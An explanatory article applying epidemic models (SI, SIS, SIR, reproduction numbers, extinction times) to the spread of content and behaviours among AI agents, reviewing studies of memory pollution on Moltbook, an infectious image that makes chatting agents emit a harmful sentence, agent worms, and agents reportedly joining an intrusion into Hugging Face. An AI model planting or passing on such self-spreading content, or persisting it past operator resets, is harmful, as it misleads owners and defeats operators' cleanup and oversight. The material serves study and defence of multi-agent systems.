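# Epidemic models of how behaviours and content spread through populations of AI agents

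## What it means for a behaviour to spread between AI agents

An epidemic model describes mathematically how something spreads from one member of a population to another. Epidemiologists built these models for infectious disease, and mathematicians later adapted them to rumours. Researchers now apply them to populations of AI agents, where what spreads may be a working habit, an opinion, a piece of text or a way round a rule. The modeller divides the population into a few groups, specifies how quickly members move between them, and uses those rates to calculate how far something will spread.

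An AI agent, in this setting, is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) running inside software that lets it act. The software gives the model instructions that describe its role and a context, which is all the text the model takes as input for its next output, including the conversation so far. Tools let the agent send messages, edit files or run programs. Memory, usually a set of text files, carries information from one session to the next.

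OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running such agents that became popular in early 2026, is a good example because many of the experiments copy it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how each session starts by loading several files into the model's prompt, including separate files for the agent's persona, behavioural instructions and long-term knowledge. The agent can edit all of them, so something it reads today can end up among its own instructions tomorrow. A scheduler, the "heartbeat", also wakes the agent without any request from its owner, every 30 minutes by default according to *Form Without Function* (2026). Agents that have joined Moltbook, a Reddit-like platform where agents post and humans can only watch, use the heartbeat to check the feed and perhaps comment or post. In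 this way, one agent's output becomes another agent's input without a human reading it in between.

### From one agent to the next

Suppose agent A posts a recommendation for version 2 of a software library. The post affects no other agent until half an hour later, when agent B's heartbeat fires, B fetches the feed, and A's post enters B's context alongside whatever B's owner was discussing. The owner asks B which version to install, and B recommends version 2. B may also write "use version 2" into its memory file. If it does, the preference outlasts the session, because the next one begins with that line in the prompt, probably without any mention of A. The following day B answers a question from agent C and includes the recommendation, which is now in C's context.

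B was exposed to the post when it entered B's context, adopted it by acting on it or storing it as its own knowledge, and retransmitted it by writing to C. Each step can happen without the next. Zhang and colleagues measured the early steps in a replica of Moltbook, using false but ordinary-looking claims. The claims misled the agent within the same session in up to 61% of cases, entered long-term memory through routine saving in up to 91%, and influenced a later session in up to 76%. The study tracked claims only as far as the agent's answer to its own user, so these figures cover exposure and adoption but not retransmission.

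Agents often adopt content without passing it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) arranged agents in a chain of brief two-agent meetings and wiped each agent's context between meetings. Some agents had stored the content in an ordinary file instead of the persona file that loads into the prompt. In 68% of these agents' later meetings, the content failed to pass because of the carrier, which often never mentioned it. Content can also spread without being adopted first. When agents share a memory that stores incoming text word for word, the system copies the content automatically, and it can reach many agents before any of them has acted on it.

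A large number of agents doing the same thing is also not in itself evidence that the behaviour spread between them. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) discuss the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators counted roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unauthorised message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. Wu and colleagues propose contagion as an explanation for such collective failures, but concede that the agents could also have reached the same board because they had common task inputs or found it independently. On a public platform, the agents' owners are another possible cause. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behind the Prompt* that, for any post by an agent, a private instruction from its owner could have produced the identical text. Two agents may therefore post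 the same claim because they read each other's posts or because their owners have similar tastes.

### States and rates

Epidemic models give every agent a state. A susceptible agent (S) has not adopted the behaviour. An infected agent (I) has adopted it and can pass it on. A recovered agent (R) has dropped it and cannot take it up again. "Infected" is a neutral term that applies equally to an agent that has picked up a better way of naming files and one that has picked up a falsehood. The letters also stand for the share of the population in each state, so the shares sum to one. In the SI model infection is permanent, in the SIS model an infected agent eventually becomes susceptible again, and in the SIR model it eventually becomes immune.

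The transmission probability, p, is the chance that an infected agent passes the behaviour to a susceptible agent in one contact. The transmission rate, β, is the expected number of agents that one infected agent infects per unit of time when all others are susceptible, so it depends on p and on how many agents the infected one contacts. The recovery rate, γ, is the chance per unit of time that an infected agent stops carrying the behaviour. The reproduction number, R0, is the expected number of agents that one infected agent infects before it recovers, when all others are susceptible. R0 is unrelated to the state R.

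Ten agents are enough to count all this by hand. Agent 1 has a habit, say ending each report with a list of its sources, and the other nine lack it. In each round every infected agent messages two others at random, and each message to a susceptible agent has an even chance of passing the habit on. That makes p = 0.5 and β = 2 × 0.5 = 1 per round. At the end of a round, every agent that began it infected has an even chance of dropping the habit for good. So γ = 0.5 per round, an infection lasts two rounds on average, and R0 = β/γ = 2. One run might go like this:

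| Round | Messages (sender → receiver) | Newly infected | Newly recovered | S | I | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1→2, 1→3 | 2 | none | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1→4, 1→5, 2→6, 2→7 | 4, 6 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2→1, 2→3, 4→6, 4→8, 6→2, 6→5 | 8 | 2, 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Agent 1 infected agents 2 and 4 before it stopped, which happens to match the R0 of 2, but in another run it might infect nobody, or five others. R0 is defined for an otherwise susceptible population, and by round 3 that condition starts to matter. Three infected agents sent six messages, but three of these went to agents 1, 2 and 6, which had already had the habit, and only one of the other three passed it on. If everyone else had been susceptible, the three carriers would have produced three new infections on average. The message from agent 2 to agent 1 also shows how the models differ. Under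 SIS rules it could have restored the habit in agent 1, and under SI rules agent 1 would never have lost it.

Published papers use these letters loosely. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), which simulates an extreme narrative spreading through a network of agents, uses β for a transmission probability, p, which is the chance that an infected agent infects each susceptible neighbour in one step. The default values are 0.45 for β and 0.1 for γ. The agents that start the narrative never recover, so they remain a source of infection however quickly the other agents drop it.

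### Plague and rumour

The SIR model goes back to Kermack and McKendrick (1927), who showed in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* that an epidemic can stop long before it runs out of people to infect. They compared their curve with weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905–06. *Epidemic Modelling* (1999) traces the use of similar mathematics for rumours to work by Anatol Rapoport and co-workers from 1948 onwards. In *Epidemics and Rumours*, Daley and Kendall (1964) also compared rumours to diseases, but warned that even the qualitative results may differ. The results depend heavily on why people stop spreading the rumour. In their model, as *On a Daley-Kendall model of random rumours* (1990) summarises it, people who know the rumour stop when they meet someone who has already heard it, whereas in the standard disease model people recover with time. The survey *Opinion Dynamics*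 (2025) now treats SI, SIS and SIR as regular tools for studying information and opinion in social networks.

### How agents differ from biological hosts

A laboratory can test a plague patient for a bacterium, but an AI agent has no built-in variable that records infection, so researchers have to choose a rule for identifying it from messages, actions or files, and these rules vary considerably. In their experiments with small teams of coding agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues had another language model read each agent's final memory file and score its advocacy of the idea in question from 0 to 3. They counted only a 3 as infection. They had also tried judging the full record of an agent's actions and questioning agents afterwards, but found both methods noisy. The memory rule can also miss infections. In one test, the model DeepSeek V3.2 wrote nothing to its memory, apparently because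 it lacked the capability, so it could not count as infected whatever it had said to its teammates.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, who had only public Moltbook posts to work with, counted a whole community as infected once at least one agent in it mentioned a given capability, such as trading or automation, and as susceptible again once the discussion stopped. As they note, this measures awareness, so it does not show whether any agent can do what it mentions. Better evidence is hard to get from outside because, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes, the configuration files of Moltbook's agents are on private machines that the platform does not expose. In the crowd simulation in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), an infected agent is one that is alarmed. An R0 for alarm and an R0 for mentions of trading are both valid, but comparing them makes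 little sense because they measure the spread of different things.

Susceptibility also varies differently among AI agents than among people, who differ by degrees, because a thousand agents may run on copies of one model and share its weaknesses. Wu and colleagues point out that common model versions and shared prompts can make failures cluster. In the chain experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune to content that spread readily among copies of Gemini 3 Flash. A population running on one model can therefore be almost entirely susceptible or almost entirely immune to a given item. Copies of the same model can still differ in susceptibility because their instructions differ. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it nearly immune, and agents with a blank persona caught more content than agents with tasks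 to do.

Agents may copy a message exactly or paraphrase it. Text that agents copied word for word kept its content over many meetings, but ideas drifted when each agent put them in its own words. One message about the moral standing of AI systems lost its position on AI rights and survived mainly as a custom of treating the next agent as real and asking it to do the same. The share of agents that became infected did not fall as the original idea faded, so a count of "infected" agents can stay high after the behaviour of interest has gone. Whether late carriers have the same infection as early ones depends on how the infection is defined.

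Agents can recover more abruptly than people recover from any illness. Wu and colleagues locate the infection in the agent's context, with the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) unchanged, so a reset can make a session susceptible again in one step. The session gains no lasting immunity, so this recovery is closer to SIS than to SIR. Wiping the context is enough only if the content has not reached a file. The chain experiments wiped every agent's context after every meeting, and the content came back from the files each time. An operator who clears both contexts and files can end the infection in a thousand agents in the same minute, raising the recovery rate γ from near zero to one.

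Other agents can also help an infected agent recover. When an infected agent met one whose instructions contained the warning, the warned agent often persuaded it to remove the content from its persona file. This resembles the rumour models more than the disease models, because a carrier's chance of recovery depends on whom it meets.

### What the simplest models assume

Kermack and McKendrick listed the assumptions behind their plague curve, including that all rats were equally susceptible and equally likely to be infected, that rates stayed constant throughout each rat's illness, and that every illness ended in death or immunity. They added that none of their assumptions strictly held and that, although the curve roughly followed the deaths, nobody should use the fit to estimate the constants. The simplest models of agent populations make similar assumptions.

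- The population is well mixed, meaning that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. Moltbook divides its agents among thousands of topic communities, and a coding team may route all its messages through one member.
- All agents are alike in how easily they catch the behaviour and how much they pass it on. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which followed content through the artifacts that agents share, 43% of the agents infected with some 20 time steps still to run infected nobody, while the top 20% of spreaders caused 62% of the infections.
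- The rates β and γ stay constant over time. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* reports that no single pair of values captured both phases of the alarm in its simulated crowd.
- Exposures act independently, so a tenth message has the same chance of success as the first, whoever sends it. Zhang and colleagues found that apparent agreement among several posters swayed agents more than any other social cue they tested, which counts against this assumption. In the crowd simulation, on the other hand, a model that allowed for such reinforcement fitted the alarm no better than the plain SIS model.

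## Permanent adoption and recovery compared

An agent catches a behaviour in the same way in the SI, SIS and SIR models. The models differ in what happens to the agent afterwards, which determines whether all agents, a steady share of them or none end up with the behaviour. The equations below assume a large, well-mixed population.

### Equations and long-run outcomes

If everyone else were susceptible, an infected agent would infect β others per unit of time. Only a share S of the population is susceptible, so new infections appear at the rate βSI. In the SI model nothing else happens:

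dI/dt = βSI, where S = 1 − I

The share of infected agents grows slowly when few are infected, fastest when half are, and slowly again when few susceptible agents remain. It follows an S-shaped curve, called the logistic curve, that levels off only when all are infected.

In the SIS model, infected agents also return to the susceptible group, at the rate γI:

dI/dt = βSI − γI, where S = 1 − I

The infected share stops changing when the infection and recovery terms are equal, at S = γ/β = 1/R0. The endemic level is therefore I = 1 − 1/R0. Individual agents keep catching and dropping the behaviour, but the total stays the same. If R0 is 1 or less, the infection dies out because each carrier infects, on average, at most one other agent before it recovers.

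In the SIR model, agents that recover leave the process for good:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Nothing refills the susceptible group, so the infection always ends, usually before it has reached everyone. To find the final size, divide the first equation by the third. This gives dS/dR = −R0·S, so S shrinks exponentially as R grows: S = exp(−R0·R), if almost everyone was susceptible at the start. At the end nobody is infected. If z is the share of agents that ever caught the behaviour, then R = z and S = 1 − z, and so

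z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

Trial and error solves this equation quickly. For R0 = 2, guessing z = 0.8 makes the right-hand side 1 − exp(−1.6) = 0.798, so the answer is just under 80%.

If agents keep a habit for two rounds on average (γ = 0.5 per round), the reproduction number R0 is 2 when β = 1 and 1.5 when β = 0.75. The SI rows of the table use the same β values with γ = 0. R0 has no finite value in those rows because a carrier never stops infecting others.

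| | β = 1 (R0 = 2) | β = 0.75 (R0 = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| SI: infected in the long run | 100% | 100% |
| SI: rounds needed to go from 1% to 50% infected | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| SIS: infected in the long run | 50% | 33% |
| SIS: share of all agents recovering per round at that level | 25% | 17% |
| SIR: infected at the peak | 15% | 6% |
| SIR: ever infected | 80% | 58% |
| SIR: infected in the long run | 0% | 0% |

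Cutting the transmission rate by a quarter only delays an SI outbreak, but it lowers the endemic level in the SIS model by a third and the final outbreak size in the SIR model by slightly more than a quarter.

The SIR outbreak at R0 = 2 stops growing when half the agents have caught the habit, because each carrier then meets only half as many susceptible agents as at the start. At that point 15% of the population is still infected, and these agents go on infecting others while the outbreak shrinks, which raises the total ever infected from 50% to 80%.

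The 80% for SIR is the share of agents that have ever had the habit, while the 50% for SIS is the share that have it at a given time. In the SIS example, a quarter of the population drops the habit each round and an equal number picks it up, so over time almost every agent has had it. The share of agents "ever infected" is therefore not enough to distinguish SIS from SI, because it climbs towards 100% in both models.

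### Two senses of "absorbing"

*Agent-based Monte Carlo simulations for reaction-diffusion models, population dynamics, and epidemic spreading* (Swailem, Dobramysl and colleagues, 2025) defines an absorbing state as one that a system can enter but cannot leave, and gives the extinction of a population as an example. In epidemic models, the term can refer to the state of one agent or of the whole population, and the two are easy to confuse.

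For each agent, the infected state is absorbing in the SI model and the recovered state is absorbing in the SIR model. An SIS agent has no absorbing state, because it can be reinfected after each recovery for as long as the behaviour circulates. The SIS population does have an absorbing state at zero infection, since no agent is left to restart the behaviour if every carrier happens to recover before passing it on.

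The SIS equation leaves out extinction by chance because it treats the infected share as a smooth quantity that can shrink indefinitely without reaching zero. In a finite population, chance will eventually produce a run of recoveries long enough to end the infection. When R0 is above 1, however, the infected share is likely to fluctuate around the endemic level for a long time first, as *Approximating time to extinction for endemic infection models* (2017) explains. This long-lived pattern of fluctuation is called the quasi-stationary distribution. According to *Extinction and quasi-stationarity for discrete-time, endemic SIS and SIR models* (2020), the average time to extinction grows exponentially with population size when R0 is above 1 but levels off when R0 is below 1. *Approximations of the Quasi-Stationary Distribution of a Logistic SIS Model* (2022) points out that when R0 is below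 1, extinction can happen too soon for the pattern to form.

The average time for a habit to die out by chance rises steeply with population size and R0. With R0 = 2 and γ = 0.5, a group of ten agents that starts with five infected loses the habit after 26 rounds on average, or about 13 hours if a round is one half-hour heartbeat. A group of 100 agents would take roughly 250 million rounds, or some 14,000 years. At R0 = 1.5, the same 100 agents would take about 4,000 rounds, or three months. Small teams can therefore lose a habit by chance, but in a large population well above the threshold the endemic level is effectively permanent.

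*Stochastic Time to Extinction of an SIQS Epidemic Model with Quiescence* (2025) notes that the time to extinction from the quasi-stationary state follows an exponential distribution, which is memoryless. An infection that has stayed near its endemic level for a thousand rounds therefore has the same expected time left as one that has just settled there.

Zero infection is an absorbing state, meaning the behaviour stays gone once no agent has it, only if the behaviour cannot return from outside the group of agents being counted. An old forum post or a shared file can infect the next agent that reads it, even though it is not counted as an agent. An agent that never drops the behaviour also keeps it from dying out, because the count cannot fall to zero while that agent is present.

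### What recovery means for an agent

An agent can lose a behaviour in several ways, and the right model depends on what each of them leaves behind.

The simplest form of recovery is forgetting. An agent with limited memory loses an item when newer ones push it out. It can store the same item again later, so this is SIS. A context reset works the same way, provided the behaviour isn't saved in a file. In the coding-team experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, the software warned agents before clearing their context and gave them one last turn to write to their memory file. An infected agent that uses this turn to save the behaviour has not recovered, and a population of such agents is closer to SI, however often their contexts are cleared.

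Agents may also correct themselves. In their account of collective loss of control, Wu and colleagues define recovery as a session recognising and interrupting its own unsafe course of action. This differs from resistance, where the agent never adopts the behaviour, and from isolation, where someone cuts the connection from outside. Here too they assume, as a modelling choice, that there is no lasting immunity, as in SIS. Their experiments tested whether an agent that took over a half-finished unsafe task would stop, and they leave the dynamics of recovery to later work. An agent that kept a note of its mistake might well resist the next exposure, in which case SIR would be the better model.

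Operators can clean up infected agents by resetting their configuration. *AgentWorm* (2026) models this as SIS, and in its tests agents never corrected the infection by themselves. The baseline projection assumes that operators clear 5% of infections per interaction cycle, which puts R0 between 21 and 32. By the formula above, 95% to 97% of agents would be infected in the long run. A more optimistic variant assumes that operators find and clean half of all infected agents in every cycle. R0 then falls to between 2.1 and 3.2, but roughly 50% to 70% of agents are still infected at any time, because a cleaned agent can be reinfected immediately. The projection shows how strongly the outcome depends on γ, but both recovery rates are assumptions about how attentive operators are, not measurements.

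A lasting warning comes closest to immunity in the SIR model. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the short warning that made agents nearly immune was part of the agents' instructions, so it survives a context reset. An operator who cleans an infected agent and then adds the warning moves that agent from I to R. Adding the warning before an agent encounters the behaviour moves it directly from S to R, as vaccination does.

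Immunity of this kind lasts only until somebody rewrites the instructions or switches the agent to a different model. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026), a theoretical proposal, extends the SIR model with a group of vaccinated agents and lets immunity decay. It uses σ for the recovery rate and γ for the rate at which recovered agents lose their immunity. Here γ remains the recovery rate and ω stands for the loss of immunity. Leaving vaccination aside, the long-run infected share is

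I = (1 − 1/R0) / (1 + γ/ω)

With R0 = 2 and γ = 0.5 per round, immunity that lasts two rounds on average gives 25% infected. Ten rounds of immunity give 8%, and a hundred rounds give 1%. The limits are 50% with no immunity (SIS) and zero with permanent immunity (SIR). Even short-lived immunity lowers the infected share considerably, but some infection persists unless the immunity is permanent.

Recovery can itself be contagious. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pass images to one another and proposes a defence that only a few of them need to run. When one of these agents detects an infectious image, it circulates a harmless image that other agents tend to pick instead. This "cure" protects an agent while it stays in the agent's memory. An infected agent recovers by receiving the cure from another agent, so its chance of recovery rises with the number of cured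 agents. The paper shows that the infection dies out if the cure converts infected agents more readily than the infectious image converts cured ones. The proof assumes very long chat histories and practically no spontaneous recovery.

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) argues that cured agents have not returned to their original state. They retrieve the cure as rigidly as infected agents retrieve the infectious image, while agents that were never infected or cured retrieve a wide range of images. This difference does not affect predictions of spread, because a cured agent has stopped passing on the infection. But it matters to an operator who wants the original agents back, and counting "recovered" agents would not reveal it.

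### The random pairwise-chat model

The defence in *Cowpox* builds on *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which derived the SIS model for chatting agents from first principles. The study simulated up to about a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023 that reads images and text. Its measured infection rates therefore come from an old generation of models, but the derivation applies to any population that communicates in the same way.

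Each agent had an album, usually of ten images, and a short record of recent conversations. In every round, the program randomly split the agents into two equal groups, questioners and answerers, and paired them off. The questioner picked an image from its album and asked about it, and the answerer replied and stored the image in its own album. If the album was full, the new image replaced the oldest one. The experimenters gave some agents an image that questioners almost always picked if they had it, and that made both the questioner and the answerer produce a fixed harmful sentence.

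The image can pass only from questioner to answerer. Gu and colleagues write β for the chance that it does, which is p here. They write γ, as here, for the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. Suppose a share I of the N agents carries the image.

1. In any one pair, the chance that the questioner is a carrier and the answerer is not is I(1 − I).
2. The chance that this pair produces a new carrier is therefore p·I(1 − I).
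3. There are N/2 pairs, so a round produces (N/2)·p·I(1 − I) new carriers on average, which is a share (p/2)·I(1 − I) of the population.
4. A share γI recovers in the same round.

In a large population, chance variation around these averages is negligible. The infected share in the next round is then (1 − γ)I + (p/2)·I(1 − I), and the corresponding differential equation is

dI/dt = (p/2)·I(1 − I) − γI

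This is the SIS equation with β = p/2. The factor of one half is there because a carrier is a questioner in only half of the rounds on average, and as an answerer it infects nobody. It follows that R0 = p/(2γ). The image persists if p is greater than 2γ, and the endemic level is

I* = 1 − 2γ/p

If the infected share starts at I0, it follows a logistic curve towards this level:

I(t) = I* / [1 + (I*/I0 − 1)·exp(−(p/2 − γ)t)]

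With a single seed, I0 = 1/N. Solving for t shows that the time needed to infect any given share below I* grows with the logarithm of N, so multiplying the population by a thousand adds the same number of rounds whatever its starting size. Gu and colleagues calculate that, with p = 1 and γ = 0, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. An attacker who had to infect agents one per round would need a thousand times as many rounds for a billion agents as for a million.

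The figure of 14 comes from the differential equation, in which newly infected agents start infecting others immediately. In the actual chat, they can't infect others until the next round, so the number of carriers grows by a factor of at most 1.5 per round on average, compared with 1.65 in the equation. Going from a million to a billion agents therefore adds about 17 rounds in the chat.

Gu and colleagues compared the formula with a simulation of 16,384 agents. With p = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives an endemic level of 75%. They assumed that carriers show symptoms, meaning they produce the harmful sentence, in 95% of rounds, so about 71% of agents should show symptoms at any time. The simulated curves agreed with the theory. Because the experimenters set the rates themselves, this agreement confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether real language-model agents have constant rates.

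### Experiments on memory length

In this model, an agent can recover when the infectious image drops out of its album. A shorter album should lose the image sooner and so raise γ. Gu and colleagues tested this with 256 language-model agents, a single seed and four versions of the image.

| Images per album | Agents showing symptoms in round 16 | Average round in which 90% first showed symptoms |
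|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44–56% | 23.0–23.8 |
| 6 | 86–90% | 16.2–18.0 |
| 10 | 78–90% | 16.6–18.4 |

Albums of two images slowed the spread considerably. For some versions, albums of ten images led to a slightly smaller share of infected agents than albums of six, which Gu and colleagues attribute to competition from the harmless images in a larger album. Lengthening the record of past conversations from 3 exchanges to 15 made no consistent difference. The infectious item was an image, so the agents did not store it in this record.

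The results for two-image albums do not fit the SIS formula well. An agent answers, and so receives an image, in about half of all rounds. If only harmless images arrived, a two-image album would lose the infectious one after about four rounds, so γ = 0.25. With p close to 1, the endemic level should then be about 50%. The measured share reached roughly 50% in round 16 and kept rising to 90%.

This is probably because other carriers keep resending the image. An agent with a two-image album loses it only when the last two images it received were both harmless. This is common when 10% of agents are carriers, but the chance is only about 1% when 90% are. The recovery rate therefore falls as the infection spreads, and the population behaves more like SI than SIS. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may vary from round to round and treat them as averages. An average is a poor approximation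 for memory eviction and overstates how well forgetting protects the population, because a short memory delays the spread but doesn't stop it from reaching almost every agent.

Another difficulty is that the study counted an agent as infected in a given round only if its output matched the harmful sentence exactly. In some runs with weaker versions of the image, the infected share suddenly dropped or stayed low, which looks like recovery. Gu and colleagues found that in these runs the image was still passing between agents at a high rate, but the carriers were producing slightly different wording or adding irrelevant text. Estimating γ from such a curve would count agents as recovered when they still carried the image and only their output had changed.

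### The million-agent result

The study's best-known result is that almost all of a million agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues introduce it with a figure whose caption describes the infectious image entering the memory of one randomly selected agent. Under the model, one initial carrier could not infect that many agents in that time. If the number of carriers grows by a factor of at most 1.5 per round on average, one carrier leads to at most 1.5³¹, or about 290,000, by round 31, even with perfect transmission and no recovery. That is little more than a quarter of the population.

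The explanation is that Gu and colleagues started the experiment with the image already in the albums of 1,024 agents, to save computing time. The population was 1,048,576 (2²⁰) agents, so one agent in 1,024 began as a carrier.

With this starting point, the round-by-round formula with p = 1 and γ = 0 gives 96.25% infected in round 22, close to the measured 96.23%. Two smaller populations that also began with one carrier in 1,024 reached 95.03% (16,384 agents) and 96.02% (131,072 agents). By round 27 the formula gives 99.9%, in line with the reported "almost all". These agents had albums of ten images and behaved as if they never recovered, which also supports the point about memory.

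Starting from one agent instead of 1,024 would have added about 17 rounds, so a single-seed run should reach 96% around round 39, with some random variation from the first few rounds. This does not affect the logarithmic growth that Gu and colleagues derived. Their runs with 256 agents did start from one seed, and the infection spread as the model predicts, but the million-agent run does not show that a single agent can infect a million in about 30 rounds.

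### SI and SIR in the same population

Few studies have run both a permanent infection and one with recovery on the same agents. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* did so with a simulation framework called EXAM. Five of the 104 agents were seeds that promoted an extreme position, opposing vaccination, masks and expert advice during a local disease outbreak. Each agent had six network links on average, and the narrative spread along these links. All agents then rated their own attitudes on six seven-point scales. The outcome was the population's average shift towards the seeds' position.

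The experimenters placed the seeds at random, in the positions with the most links, or in a connected cluster that started from well-linked positions.

| Placement of the five seeds | Shift under SI | Shift under SIR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.16 | 3.15 |
| Clustered | 3.11 | 3.37 |
| Most-connected | 3.15 | 3.66 |

The largest shift possible on these scales was about 4.5 points, so all six conditions produced most of the possible shift. Seed placement made almost no difference under SI, but under SIR the gap between random and most-connected seeds was half a point.

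There is a good theoretical reason to expect such a pattern. In a connected network, a permanently adopted behaviour eventually reaches every agent wherever it starts, so the position of the seeds affects only how fast it spreads. With recovery, a chain of transmission can break when a carrier recovers before passing the behaviour on. A seed with many links starts more chains, so it is less likely that all of them break early.

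At the rates used here, however, chains of infection rarely break. With p = 0.45 and γ = 0.1, the chance that an infected agent fails to reach a given susceptible neighbour and then recovers in the same step is 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055. If it neither succeeds nor recovers, it tries again, so its chance of reaching that neighbour before recovering is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.055), or about 89%. If an agent has six neighbours and all of them catch the narrative, its chance of escaping is about two in a million. The seeds never recovered, which makes a broken chain even less likely. SIR should therefore have reached practically the same agents as SI, whatever the placement.

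This theory also cannot explain why the largest shift occurred under SIR, since recovery can only reduce the number of agents that an infection reaches. A more likely cause is the way the simulation turned infection into exposure. Under SI, an agent's exposure built up with repeated contact. Under SIR, it depended on the agent's state when the spreading stopped. Agents that were still infected received the strongest exposure, and recovered agents received less. Spreading stopped when no susceptible agents remained, which would probably happen sooner with well-connected seeds. Fewer agents would then have time to recover, so more would receive the strongest exposure, and the shift would increase even if no additional agents were infected. This does not obviously explain why clustered seeds did better than scattered ones, since clustered seeds share many of their neighbours and should, if anything,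 spread the narrative more slowly. Counts of infected and recovered agents at the end of each run would help to settle the question.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Each figure is an average of three runs, with no estimate of uncertainty. A half-point difference is large compared with the range of 0.05 across the SI conditions, so chance may not be the whole explanation, but three runs are too few to tell. The simulation allowed at most five rounds of opinion updates, and more than 96% of the final shift appeared in the first round. The ratings therefore contain almost no information about how the shift developed over time, which is where SI and SIR differ most. The experiment is weak evidence that placement and recovery interact, and it would need to be repeated with a lower transmission probability and the same exposure rule for both models.

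In another experiment in the study, some agents' opinions largely recovered even though they still counted as infected. The experiment used the SI model to spread an extreme political narrative before an election, and compared four language models. With three of them, the population's opinions shifted by 2.8 to 2.9 points and stayed there. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, opinions had shifted by 2.5 points after the first round, but the shift had shrunk to 0.9 by the fifth. Every agent that the narrative had reached remained infected because the SI rule for delivering the narrative made infection permanent, regardless of the agents' opinions.

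## The reproduction number and the threshold at one

At the start of an SIS or SIR outbreak, nearly every agent that a carrier contacts is susceptible. S is then close to 1, and the infection equation in both models reduces to

dI/dt = (β − γ)I

The infected share is proportional to exp((β − γ)t), so it grows if β is larger than γ and shrinks if β is smaller. Dividing both rates by γ turns β > γ into R0 > 1, which is the epidemic threshold. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5 per round, the infected share initially grows by a factor of about 1.65 per round. With β = 0.4 and the same γ, it shrinks by about 10% per round.

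### Counting infections by generation

The threshold also follows from simple counting. In *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion* (2017), Dodds considers a carrier that meets one random agent per time step. In the first step it infects p agents on average. It is still infected in the second step with probability 1 − γ, which adds (1 − γ)p, and the third step adds (1 − γ)²p. The whole series sums to p/γ. A carrier that contacts m agents per step infects m times as many, so

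R0 = mp/γ

The condition p > 2γ for the pairwise chat in *Agent Smith* is the case m = ½.

The agents that the seed infects are the first generation, the agents they infect are the second, and so on. Generation g contains R0^g agents on average, which shrinks towards zero if R0 is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1. This model is called a branching process. It assumes that carriers infect others independently and never run short of susceptible agents, which is reasonable early on in a large population. Miller (2018) points out in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* that SIS and SIR are equivalent at this stage. Too few agents have recovered for it to matter whether they can catch the behaviour again.

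### Outbreaks below the threshold

When R0 is below 1, adding up the generations gives the expected size of an outbreak from one seed:

1 + R0 + R0² + … = 1/(1 − R0)

Including the seed, the average outbreak is 5 agents at R0 = 0.8, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Individual outbreaks vary widely around these averages. Miller gives an example with R0 = 0.9 in which 30% of carriers infect three others and the rest infect nobody. The average outbreak is ten agents, but 70% of outbreaks consist of the seed alone.

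An infection below the threshold can still do steady harm if new seeds keep arriving, for example because agents keep finding an old forum post or owners keep giving their agents the same instruction. Ten new seeds a day cause 50 infections a day at R0 = 0.8 and 200 a day at R0 = 0.95. If each infection lasts half a day on average, about 100 agents are infected at any time when R0 = 0.95. An operator who counts only infected agents can't distinguish this from an endemic infection above the threshold.

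Tracing the source of each infection would tell the two apart. With a constant supply of seeds and R0 below 1, the share of infections that come from other agents equals R0, so it is 80% at R0 = 0.8. Reducing R0 further once it is below 1 is still worthwhile, since going from 0.95 to 0.8 prevents three quarters of the infections.

### The chance that an outbreak takes off

Above the threshold, a seed may still infect nobody, or infect a few agents that all recover before passing the behaviour on. Let q be the probability that an outbreak from one seed dies out while it is small. For this to happen, every agent that the seed infects must start a chain that also dies out. If π(k) is the probability that a carrier infects exactly k agents, then

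q = π(0) + π(1)q + π(2)q² + …

The value q = 1 always solves this equation. When R0 is above 1, the equation also has a smaller solution, which Miller shows is the correct one.

The probability q that a behaviour starting with one carrier dies out depends on how much carriers differ. If they all stay infected for the same length of time and pass the behaviour on at random moments, the number of agents each one infects follows a Poisson distribution, and q = exp(−R0(1 − q)).

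If recovery happens at a constant rate γ, as in the SIS and SIR equations, infectious periods vary exponentially, with many short ones and a few very long ones. The next event for a single carrier is then either recovery, with probability γ/(β + γ), or a new infection, which leaves two carriers whose chains must both die out. So

q = γ/(β + γ) + [β/(β + γ)]q²

and the smaller solution is q = γ/β = 1/R0.

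| Chance that an outbreak from one seed dies out | R0 = 1.5 | R0 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson numbers of infections | 42% | 20% |
| Each carrier infects three agents or none | 62% | 37% |
| Exponentially varying infectious periods | 67% | 50% |

At R0 = 2, a third of carriers with exponentially varying periods infect nobody, compared with 14% in the Poisson case. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (2020) reports that outbreaks are generally more likely to become established when the number of infections varies less between carriers. Agents that a scheduler resets a fixed time after infection would be close to the Poisson case. If owners reset their agents at unpredictable times, the exponential case is probably a better approximation.

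Under the rules of the ten-agent example, spread in a large population has a 24% chance of dying out. This is close to the Poisson figure because every carrier sends two messages before it can recover.

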